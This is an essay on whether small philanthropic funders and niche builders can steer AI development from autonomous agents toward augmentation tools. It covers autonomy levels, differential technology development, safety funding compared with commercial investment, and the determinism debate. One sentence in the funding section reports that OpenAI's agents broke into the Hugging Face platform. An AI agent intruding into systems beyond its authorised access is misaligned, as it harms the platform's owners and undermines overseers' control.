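# Can small funders and niche builders change the direction of AI development?

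## What it would mean to change the direction of AI

The direction of AI development is which AI systems developers build, in what order, how soon, and how widely people use each of them. Much of the commercial effort now goes into autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction between steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found more than twice as many research papers mentioning AI agents in 2025 as in 2020 to 2024 combined. It also cites a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of respondents, from 1,993 companies, said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, though it warns that such figures are prone to hype. A much smaller group of philanthropies, nonprofits and companies would rather see more augmentation tools, which improve a person's own reasoning, judgment or coordination with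 others while that person still makes the decisions.

The frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models, and their investors and parent companies pay for the computing power in the hope of a return. Small funders are grant-makers whose AI budgets are tiny compared with what those laboratories and investors spend. Niche builders are small nonprofits, research groups and companies that make AI tools, tests or practices that the large firms neglect. Some are mission-driven companies, whose founders pursue a stated public benefit and value it at least as much as profit.

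Funders and builders often work together. The nonprofit Future of Life Foundation, for instance, supported Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which he wrote with Lizka Vaintrob for the research group Forethought. Small builders also depend on large ones. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini). A nonprofit with a handful of staff has even less chance of training a rival model than the developers of those agents do.

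### One task, two designs

Suppose a minister must decide by Friday whether to pay for a flood barrier at a river mouth, and an official has to prepare the decision.

With an autonomous agent, the official types one instruction asking for a recommendation on the barrier. The agent splits the job into parts, searches for studies of the river, downloads the flood records, and writes and runs code to compare costs. It finds two conflicting estimates of how often the river will flood, picks one, drafts the submission and emails it to the finance ministry for comment. The official reads a finished text and can accept it or send it back.

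With an augmentation tool, the official writes the questions. The tool finds the same studies and shows that the two flood estimates differ by a factor of three because one leaves out the storms of the last decade. It also shows that the barrier pays for itself only if the higher estimate is right. The official then has to judge which estimate to believe, and may take that question to the minister as the one the whole decision depends on.

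Both systems could run on the same model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that has to ask before every action still has low autonomy. In the paper's example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the software tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. An "operator" does the planning, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code. A "collaborator" shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A "consultant" gives feedback on a plan that the agent makes and carries out. As the agent's autonomy increases further, the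 user becomes an "approver" and finally an "observer".

So there is a scale between the flood-barrier agent and the flood-barrier tool, and people use the word "agent" for much of it. The index by Staufer and colleagues included only products that could work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, act on their surroundings (by changing files, for example) and cope with loosely specified tasks. But it required only the collaborator level of autonomy, where the user still does part of the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Rising sales of products with "agent" in the name are therefore weak evidence of how many decisions people have handed over to AI.

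The label "augmentation" can mislead too, because people may rely too heavily on a tool meant to assist them. A minister who signs whatever the tool lists first, for example, is making the decision only formally. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at the first level of one of its autonomy scales.

### Four changes that share a name

People who say they want to "change the direction of AI" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

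Timing changes when a tool arrives sooner than it would have without help. Showing this requires the date the tool met a stated standard and an estimate of when it would otherwise have done so. The estimate is the harder part, but useful clues are how soon an unaided rival met the same standard and what rivals were planning before the tool came out.

Changing the order means changing which of two things comes first, usually a protection and the danger it protects against. If AI systems that can help design a dangerous virus arrive in month 20, and the screening system that would catch orders for its genetic material is due in month 22, bringing the screening forward by three months puts it in place a month before the danger. With the screening due in month 30, the same three months would cut the unprotected period from ten months to seven but wouldn't change the order. Evidence of a change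 in order has to cover both dates, and the protection's date is when people start using it, since publishing a prototype doesn't screen any orders.

Developers can also change how they design their systems. For example, a laboratory whose agents used to run to the end of a task might make them stop and consult the user at each important choice. This changes the design without giving up any capability. Evidence of the change would appear in the laboratory's technical documents, training methods and default settings. It also matters whether the laboratory keeps the new practice if it loses customers over it, since a practice dropped in the next release has not changed the direction of AI much.

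Share means the proportion of the world's AI use that goes to one kind of system. It cannot be calculated from a single product's user numbers. In a hypothetical example, augmentation tools grow from one million users to two million while autonomous agents grow from ten million to forty million. The tools' user numbers double, but their share falls from about 9% to about 5%. Any measure of share must also specify whether it counts users, hours, tasks or money, because these can give different answers.

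### What would have happened anyway

All four changes are measured against what would have happened without the actor, which nobody can observe. The difference between that and what did happen is the actor's counterfactual effect. For example, a nonprofit might release a fact-checking tool in March, and a frontier laboratory might build the same function into its chatbot in September. If the laboratory would have released the function in November anyway, the nonprofit's effect was to bring that release forward by two months, plus whatever good its own tool did in the meantime. If the laboratory never looked at the nonprofit's work, the nonprofit had no effect on the September release.

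Adoption alone therefore proves little, and a funder's effect is less direct than a builder's because another donor might have paid for the same tool. If there was an even chance that another donor would have done so at once, and without any donor the function would have come four months later, the expected gain from the grant is two months. These inputs are mostly guesswork, so it helps to have firmer evidence, such as dated internal documents or a comparison between projects that narrowly won a grant and projects that narrowly missed one.

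In the *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that money spent speeding up an application may only displace work the market would have paid for, so that development returns to its old path once the funding stops. How readily others would have done the same work is the question of replaceability. They add that automating research faster in one field could also speed up AI progress in general, and anyone who thinks that dangerous should subtract it from the benefit. They expect this spillover to be very small for something like a negotiation tool, which may add a little to the excitement that draws investors into AI but also pulls talented people away from other AI work.

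### Differential technology development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies are developed and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom added that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are, which matters a great deal for small funders.

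His list of technologies worth promoting, which looks odd today, includes intelligence augmentation, surveillance and superintelligence. The first is close to what supporters of augmentation tools want. He included superintelligence because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point and that an early one could help with the other risks. Twelve years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that it matters when, by whom and in what context a technology is developed, as well as whether it is developed at all, and that turning "funding spigots" on or off can affect those circumstances.

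The idea stayed mostly within a small circle until *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) restated it for people who study and fund innovation. This version is about relative timing across a whole portfolio of technologies. It may help to delay technologies that increase risk and to advance three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. Low-emission energy is the paper's model case. An augmentation tool might qualify as defensive if it helps officials spot a threat in time, or as a substitute if buyers would take it in place of an autonomous agent. It is far from obvious that they would. An office that wants the flood-barrier paper written by Friday without anyone working on it could not use the tool instead of an agent.

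Applying the principle requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to shift its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues judged both "sometimes viable" and named philanthropic funders among those who might use the principle. They believed their article was the first academic one to set it out comprehensively. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was funding Sandbrink's doctorate. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name and widened "delay" to "delay or halt".

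Vitalik Buterin (2023), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a more popular version of this idea in *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", a play on "e/acc" or effective accelerationism, the movement that wants all technology to develop faster. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Fortune (2023) presented the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued that markets drive progress. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but denies that maximising profit will by itself steer it in the right direction. He and Bostrom both want to speed up good technologies, but they disagree about which ones are good. Bostrom's list of technologies to promote includes surveillance, whereas Buterin sees surveillance by a central power as one of the main dangers.

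For AI, Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), recommends building tools rather than highly autonomous agents. It also responds to the criticism he found most compelling, that if very powerful AI is only a few years off, there is no time to build all the good things first, and someone has to slow down the bad ones as well. Buterin proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Both are jobs for governments. A small funder could pay for the lobbying or the technical groundwork, but that is different work from building tools.

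The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) described the problem more generally as aligning the institutions of a liberal society, and crucially the market, with differential technology development. On that view, a grant that speeds up one tool leaves the underlying problem in place unless it also changes what the market rewards.

### Applications and paradigms

Forethought breaks the idea down for AI. In a recorded conversation about the paper, Vaintrob described a grid with two dimensions, one for whether to speed things up or slow them down and the other for whether to do so to applications or paradigms. An application is a particular use of AI, such as a forecasting system or an automated negotiator. A paradigm is an underlying way of building AI that many applications depend on.

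Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus on one corner of the grid, speeding up applications. They reason that anyone can build a helpful tool, while slowing a harmful one usually takes wide agreement, because if one developer holds back, others step in. Forethought sorts the promising applications into those that help people understand the world, help them coordinate, or target a particular risk such as a pandemic. The paper argues that some of these applications could arrive months or even years sooner.

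Changing the paradigm could achieve more, but it is also harder. Later work builds on earlier foundations, so a well-timed push could have lasting effects. But dominant paradigms often come from well-funded developers, and which paradigm wins may be partly inevitable. Forethought suggests that the realistic aim is to get a promising early paradigm enough investment for a serious trial. Its example of a safer paradigm is the "scaffolded" agent, a language model inside ordinary software that directs it from step to step, which people can inspect more easily than an agent trained as a single whole. Since this is still an agent, someone could succeed in promoting safer paradigms without changing the balance between agents and augmentation tools.

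According to the paper, the line between an application and a change of paradigm is blurry, since an application of one generation sometimes becomes the foundation of the next. The line is still worth drawing. A forecasting assistant for ministries is an application, and its backers succeed if it comes early enough and ministers use it. A general move among frontier laboratories towards systems that consult their users would be much closer to a change of paradigm, and only a lasting shift in design or share would show that it had happened. People who make claims about the "direction of AI" tend to promise this kind of general move but offer evidence about applications like the assistant.

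### Routes open to a small actor

A small funder or niche builder might try to bring about any of these changes in several ways. It can build or fund a useful tool before the market would otherwise produce one. It can develop an idea or a working prototype that the laboratories then adopt in their own systems. It can publish a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Feng and colleagues say that current benchmarks measure whether systems finish tasks without help, so a new benchmark could give developers a different goal. A funder or builder can also start or finance a company that wins its own users, or that a larger firm buys or imitates. It can promise in advance to buy a tool that meets a stated standard, which gives developers a reason to try to make one. And it can provide better tools to the few people whose decisions bind everyone else. Vaintrob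 worries that good tools will go unused and sees this as one way around the problem.

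## How philanthropic money compares with commercial investment

Each of these routes costs money, and the people who want to use them have much less than commercial investors. By one comparison, philanthropic grants for AI safety (work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) totaled about $217 million in 2025, while investment in AI companies totaled roughly $202 billion, or about $930 for every $1 of grants. Both figures are less certain than they look, and neither measures spending on augmentation tools.

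### Checking the two figures

The $217 million figure comes from *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), which modeled how much new donor money could reach the field over ten years. The model starts from a rounded $0.22 billion for 2025. The $217 million is derived from a remark that $326 million would be about 1.5 times that year's total, so the estimate is only precise to about $220 million.

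The real total may be higher than $220 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says it directed more than $60 million to the field in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, typically grants $30 million to $40 million a year. Those two would account for over two-fifths of the $220 million, yet the largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, previously called Open Philanthropy. According to an Associated Press article carried by the American broadcaster KSL, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, though most of its causes, such as global health and animal welfare, are unrelated to AI. The $220 million also excludes non-philanthropic funding, such as government grants and the frontier laboratories' spending on their own safety teams.

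The $202 billion is harder to confirm because it depends on which companies count as AI companies. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) uses S&P Global Market Intelligence data on firms that make generative AI applications, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These firms raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about double their total for all of 2025. This puts 2025 at about $109 billion and brings the ratio to roughly 1 to 500. The $202 billion figure might be higher because it also includes makers of robots, chips or self-driving cars.

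Investment totals also leave out what companies spend from their own revenue. Google and Microsoft, for instance, can pay for data centres with profits from older businesses. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic alone has signed leases and other deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it in the next 12 months. Adding that $70 billion to the investment totals would count some money twice, since investors will in effect pay for part of it.

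| Money | Period | Amount | For each $1 of 2025 safety grants | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety, from PierreChuzeville | 2025 | about $220 million | $1 | Government grants and the laboratories' own safety research |
| Grants for augmentation tools | 2025 | no known total | – | – |
| Investment in generative AI companies, derived from James | 2025 | about $109 billion | about $500 | Other AI companies and spending from revenue |
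| Investment in AI companies, unconfirmed | 2025 | about $202 billion | about $920 | Spending from revenue |
| Investment in generative AI companies, from James | January to June 2026 | $217.7 billion | about $990 | Other AI companies and spending from revenue |
| Computing and infrastructure that Anthropic has contracted for, from Ortutay | 12 months from November 2026 | $70 billion | about $320 | Every other company's spending |

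The most important figure for this comparison, total philanthropic funding for augmentation tools, is missing because funders have no common category for them. One funder may record a forecasting tool for ministries as AI safety, while another records it as science or better government. The total is probably well below philanthropic funding for AI safety, since few large funders name such tools among their priorities.

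### Why the ratio settles little

The ratio compares totals, but a funder needs to know what the next dollar would do. That depends on how much others already spend on the same thing, and commercial investment is very concentrated. Of the $217.7 billion that James reports for the first half of 2026, OpenAI raised $120 billion and Anthropic $65 billion, or 85% between them. In the second quarter, the 17 deals other than Anthropic's totaled only about $5 billion. Most of this money pays for a few companies to train and run general models. Very little of it pays for studies of, say, whether officials notice mistakes in AI-written briefings. A funder who pays for such a study may be the only one doing so.

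Some useful work is very cheap. Suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion, and that testing the flood-barrier tool on 40 past decisions with a panel of officials costs $500,000. Adding the cost of the test to the training budget would increase that budget by 0.05%, too little to make a noticeable difference to the model. A dataset of old forecasts and their outcomes might cost about as much as the test, and a first prototype might cost less.

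Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, shows what a larger grant can buy. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Anthropic's computing contracts for the next year average about $8 million an hour, so the grant would cover them for about four and a half hours.

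The ratio of philanthropic to commercial money does matter when philanthropists and companies bid for the same thing. A nonprofit that needs an experienced machine-learning engineer has to compete with the laboratories' salaries, and one that wants millions of users has to compete with their marketing. A grant in an empty niche is less likely to fund something that would have happened anyway, but the result could still be useless. Sometimes nobody has built the tool because nobody wants it. Investors may also expect a large company to build it. James notes that they are cautious about start-ups outside the big model developers because dominant companies keep releasing competing products.

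### Paid, pledged and projected money

The figures for 2025 are already out of date. By Longview's count, the money it has moved to AI risk reduction since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. That increase is about four-fifths of the model's total for the whole field in 2025. A much larger change may come from the wealth of the AI companies.

Anthropic, which began in 2021 as a small, safety-focused breakaway from OpenAI, started trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised $93.5 billion and that a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. Almost all of this money goes to the business. The listing matters to philanthropy because founders and staff will eventually be able to sell their shares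 on a public market or give them to charities that can sell them.

Very little of the wealth from Anthropic has reached charities so far. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company pledged $50 million in November to a fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other local causes. Anthropic has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. The $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is political spending rather than charity.

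The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has paid out more. Its spokesman said in October 2026 that it had distributed $855 million since March, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). This is nearly four times the model's 2025 figure for AI safety, but the foundation also funds medical research and work on AI's economic effects, for which it set aside $250 million in May. The foundation also owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025 and more than $180 billion in February 2026. The $855 million is less than half of 1% of the February value. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its next funding round, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That would make a 26% stake worth $325 billion, though no investor has yet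 paid that price.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify. The company has contributed 846.8 million shares to it, 5% of the total, worth about $70 billion at a price of $83 each. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it has announced no timetable for giving anything away. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Unlike an American private foundation, a company-owned fund does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. The New Indian Express quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, as warning that decisions stay with the company and that transparency is voluntary.

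About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares through a matching programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion, at a share price of $95. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* supports the second figure. It reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, which would be worth a little over $52 billion at $95 each. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will then put them into donor-advised funds, which hold donations until the donor recommends a charity and have no yearly minimum payout.

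The seven founders' pledge is larger and less certain. They say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have yet to decide on amounts, dates or recipients. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, but they sold more than 23 million in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought in nearly $2 billion.

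Press totals often combine these amounts. Anthropic says that roughly a fifth of its shares will serve public purposes, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* repeats the figure. It combines shares in a fund that the company controls with pledges that the founders can withdraw. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion leaves out the founders' pledges but counts the whole fund, which is not required to spend anything. Estimates of yearly giving are even further removed from actual payments. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, which OpenAI does not plan to do before 2027.

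### Whether these funders are still small

Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and even Coefficient Giving are small compared with the AI laboratories. Anthropic's computing costs of $70 billion over the next year are almost nine times what Coefficient has given to all its causes since 2014.

The OpenAI Foundation and the Public Benefit Fund have large assets, but their annual spending matters more. If Anthropic's fund paid out 5% of its assets a year, roughly the minimum for an American private foundation, it would spend about $5 billion a year at the early December share price, or $1 for every $14 of Anthropic's computing costs. That is a much higher ratio than 1 to 500, but reaching it would require the fund to adopt a payout rule it has no duty to follow and to spend the entire payout on AI.

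These two funders are also tied to the laboratories, rather than outsiders trying to change what they do. A frontier laboratory owns the Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board. The foundation could therefore affect what OpenAI builds far more directly than by making grants. Money and control are also separate for Anthropic's founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company they own holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, so they would not lose that voting power just by giving away 80% of their ordinary shares. An independent trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board.

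Nobody has promised any of this new money to augmentation tools. Anthropic's main example for its fund is AI's effect on jobs, and the company says it will keep its safety research in-house. The OpenAI Foundation's four areas are life sciences, economic effects, support for communities and "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. A tool that helps officials spot an outbreak might fit there, but a general tool for better policy decisions is less likely to. Anthropic's employees may be a better prospect. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Among existing funders, Tallinn names AI assistance for human intelligence as a priority, but his fund spreads its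 $30 million to $40 million over about 100 grants a year.

### How much the field could use

More money would help only if organisations could spend it well. In the base case of PierreChuzeville's model, yearly funding for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can turn large holdings into cash. The field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year, or about 13% of the funding. Unused money would build up to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field could not absorb a full year's funding until 2033.

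PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. It rests on assumptions about private valuations, donors' behaviour and how fast organisations can grow, and at least one of these already looks too low. Longview moved about $177 million in the first half of 2026, and Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, plans to give up to $100 million this year across its causes. Coefficient is more than doubling its AI safety grants. Even allowing for some overlap, the field may well have passed $0.41 billion a year early. Organisations can probably grow somewhat faster than assumed, though this doesn't show that the field could handle a sixteenfold jump.

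A tenth of the $0.92 billion would give augmentation tools $92 million in 2028, and a hundredth would give them about $9 million. Donors outside AI safety could add far more, since 1% of Berger's projected $40 billion would be $400 million a year. All three shares are rough illustrations, because no donor has announced one. Even $9 million would pay for 18 tests like the one of the flood-barrier tool, though it would be a tiny fraction of the budget for training a frontier model.

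Tool builders might not be able to spend $400 million a year usefully at first. They can buy computing power and access to the laboratories' models within days, but it takes much longer to find people who understand both machine learning and how ministries work, and to find ministries willing to try a prototype. Even GiveDirectly, a charity that only sends cash to poor households by phone, has spent months preparing for a surge in donations. According to the article on KSL's site, it had to build a supply chain for $15 mobile phones because recipients without one couldn't get the money. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that deploying philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

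### Money that rises and falls with AI share prices

The new money also creates a problem for independent scrutiny of frontier AI. Stan argues that funding for this scrutiny is coming to depend on the laboratories' valuations. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds Redwood's work. It was founded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes a personal motive to protect the company, but how much the nonprofit can give still depends on Anthropic's share price.

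That price has moved a great deal. It closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell below $83 within a week. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* puts that day's close at $121.04. Between the November low and the December close, the value of the shares behind TechCrunch's $156 billion estimate rose from about $121 billion to about $199 billion. That increase is about 350 times the model's total for AI safety grants in 2025. The estimate excludes the founders' pledge, which was worth about $163 billion at the December close.

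When the share price rises, the Public Benefit Fund's shares gain value and it may also receive more of them. If the baseline is the listing price of $83, as TechCrunch reported, the fund could receive the next 2% at about $124.50. The December close was less than 3% below that.

If investigators uncovered a serious safety failure at a laboratory and its shares lost half their value, donors who hold those shares would have half as much to give, just when more investigation was needed. The laboratory would also find it harder to raise money, so the ratio between commercial and philanthropic spending might hardly change. But the investigators' salaries would stay the same, so some of them would lose their jobs. Having several donors would help less than usual if most of them own shares in AI companies. Both sources in PierreChuzeville's model, for instance, depend on the market for AI shares.

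Money can also affect what people choose to investigate. Wolfolds observes that nonprofits tend to shift their programmes towards "where the money is", and a group that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's staff has a reason to avoid criticising Anthropic. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI shows that a group with this kind of funding can examine a frontier laboratory. It isn't a hard test of independence, though, because OpenAI is a rival of Anthropic, whose shares Coefficient's founders had owned. A critical report on Anthropic from a group that relies on Anthropic money would be much stronger evidence.

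Donors could reduce the dependence by making their gifts irrevocable or by diversifying them. A donor can't take back an irrevocable gift after an unwelcome report, but if the gift is in shares, the charity still loses money when the price falls. Selling the shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere deals with that risk, but a donor who sells first and keeps the cash can still change their mind. The most secure arrangement would combine the two, with a donor permanently giving shares to an independent endowment that sells them and pays for scrutiny over many years. Andrew Carnegie did something similar with what remained of his fortune, and his trust has been making grants for more than a century.

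Groups that examine the laboratories can also look for donors whose money comes from elsewhere. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's main backers, went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild-animal research, told the Associated Press that effective altruists learned from this not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play an outsize role. Berger also says he doesn't expect Coefficient to dominate.

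The largest sums cannot arrive quickly. Anthropic's founders can sell part of their holdings after about 180 days, but the restriction on the rest may last until November 2027. The OpenAI Foundation has no public market for its shares until OpenAI lists. Until then, a charity that plans its budget around these gifts has to guess what the shares will be worth and whether the donors will still want to give them.

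## The argument that market forces decide the outcome

More money would make little difference if economic competition has already settled which AI systems get built. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that it has. They say developers face a false choice between building agents that automate whole jobs and building tools that help people do their work. They think agents will come because they are so much more useful than such tools, and that people can decide only whether to hasten them or wait for someone else to build them. They expect much the same technologies to appear in "roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now.

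The three authors founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. Its launch statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, describes its products as simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data. The essay closes with an invitation to apply for a job there, so the authors gain if engineers believe them. That is a reason to check their evidence, which comes in support of an argument with four steps:

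1. Technologies appear soon after their preconditions exist.
2. Competition between firms and between countries selects the most productive technologies.
3. Full automation is more productive than assistance.
4. Steering AI towards assistance can therefore only delay full automation.

This argument is a form of technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) draws on the political scientist Allan Dafoe to describe a strong and a weaker version. In the strong version, technology follows its own logic and dictates social change. In the weaker one, society influences technology, but technical momentum matters more. Barnett and his co-authors are close to the strong version, although they attribute much of the outcome to economic incentives.

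### Inventions that arrive in pairs

The evidence for the first step is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

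They add that societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. The Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and a standing army. For AI, they infer from Nvidia's revenue that there was first enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Technologies depend on earlier ones. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* maps more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 connections. But a map of prerequisites doesn't show how long people took to build on them. A list of things invented twice also leaves out anything nobody invented until long after it became possible.

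Luke Drago looks for such cases in *Technocalvinism*. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI aligned with individual users, so he has a commercial interest on the other side of the argument. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push carts themselves. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete was forgotten for nearly two thousand years.

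Some long delays fit the determinists' account better than they first appear to. Cornelius Drebbel built the first navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries. *Human agency at stake*, a reply to the debate by a writer who signs as senyakk, explains that Drebbel had no adequate propulsion or life support. The preconditions for a useful submarine were missing. It is harder to explain the Mesoamerican wheel this way.

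These cases disprove a universal law, but they are weak evidence about AI. The societies in them had nothing like today's laboratories, which read one another's papers and compete for the same customers. A useful method is unlikely to go unused for centuries among such laboratories.

Drago's stronger point is that there is no reason in principle why tools for cyberattack must come before tools for cyberdefence, since building a better defence doesn't require building a better attack first. The paired inventions show that a single technology tends to arrive once its preconditions exist, but not which of two technologies comes first when both have the same preconditions. The flood-barrier agent and the flood-barrier tool, for example, could run on the same model. If anything determines their order, it must be competition.

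### What competition selects

Competition can favour a technology that few people want. A firm that adopts a more productive method can undercut its rivals, which then copy the method or lose customers. A country that adopts it can become richer and better armed than its neighbours, which then copy it or fall behind and sometimes lose wars. Dafoe's 2015 account of determinism relies on this kind of economic and military selection.

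Barnett and his co-authors support this argument with examples of failed attempts to restrain technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government, but the policy collapsed within five years.

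Nuclear power and human cloning seem to contradict this argument, since the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations and no country has developed human cloning. The authors answer that nuclear power had substitutes that cost about the same, while cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. This leaves them with the narrower claim that nobody can hold back a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no close substitute. They believe AI is such a technology.

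Drago calls this argument unfalsifiable, because a determinist can dismiss any technology that people did hold back as unimportant. The objection is partly fair. One could assess speed, size and lack of substitutes in advance, but the essay gives no thresholds for them, so a reader can't tell which results would count against the argument.

His examples are renewable energy and the Apollo programme. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power for years when they couldn't compete with fossil fuels, and now they can. Apollo put people on the moon without waiting for a market and gave makers of integrated circuits a stable early customer. Both cases show that current prices need not decide which technology wins. They are less encouraging for a small funder, because both depended on vast amounts of public money.

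OpenAI is a closer comparison. Drago points out that it began as a nonprofit with $1 billion from donors who expected no return, and that Google gave away the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have earned more. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, and the GPT-4 dates suggest a much smaller effect, since the model arrived only about two years after the computing power needed to build it. The donors were also supporting work that investors later put a lot of money into, which someone who backs augmentation tools because the market neglects them can't count on.

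### Why tools tend to become agents

The third step, that full automation beats assistance, has the most support. Barnett and his co-authors compare a person using a vacuum cleaner to a robot that cleans by itself. Each vacuum cleaner needs a person to operate it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

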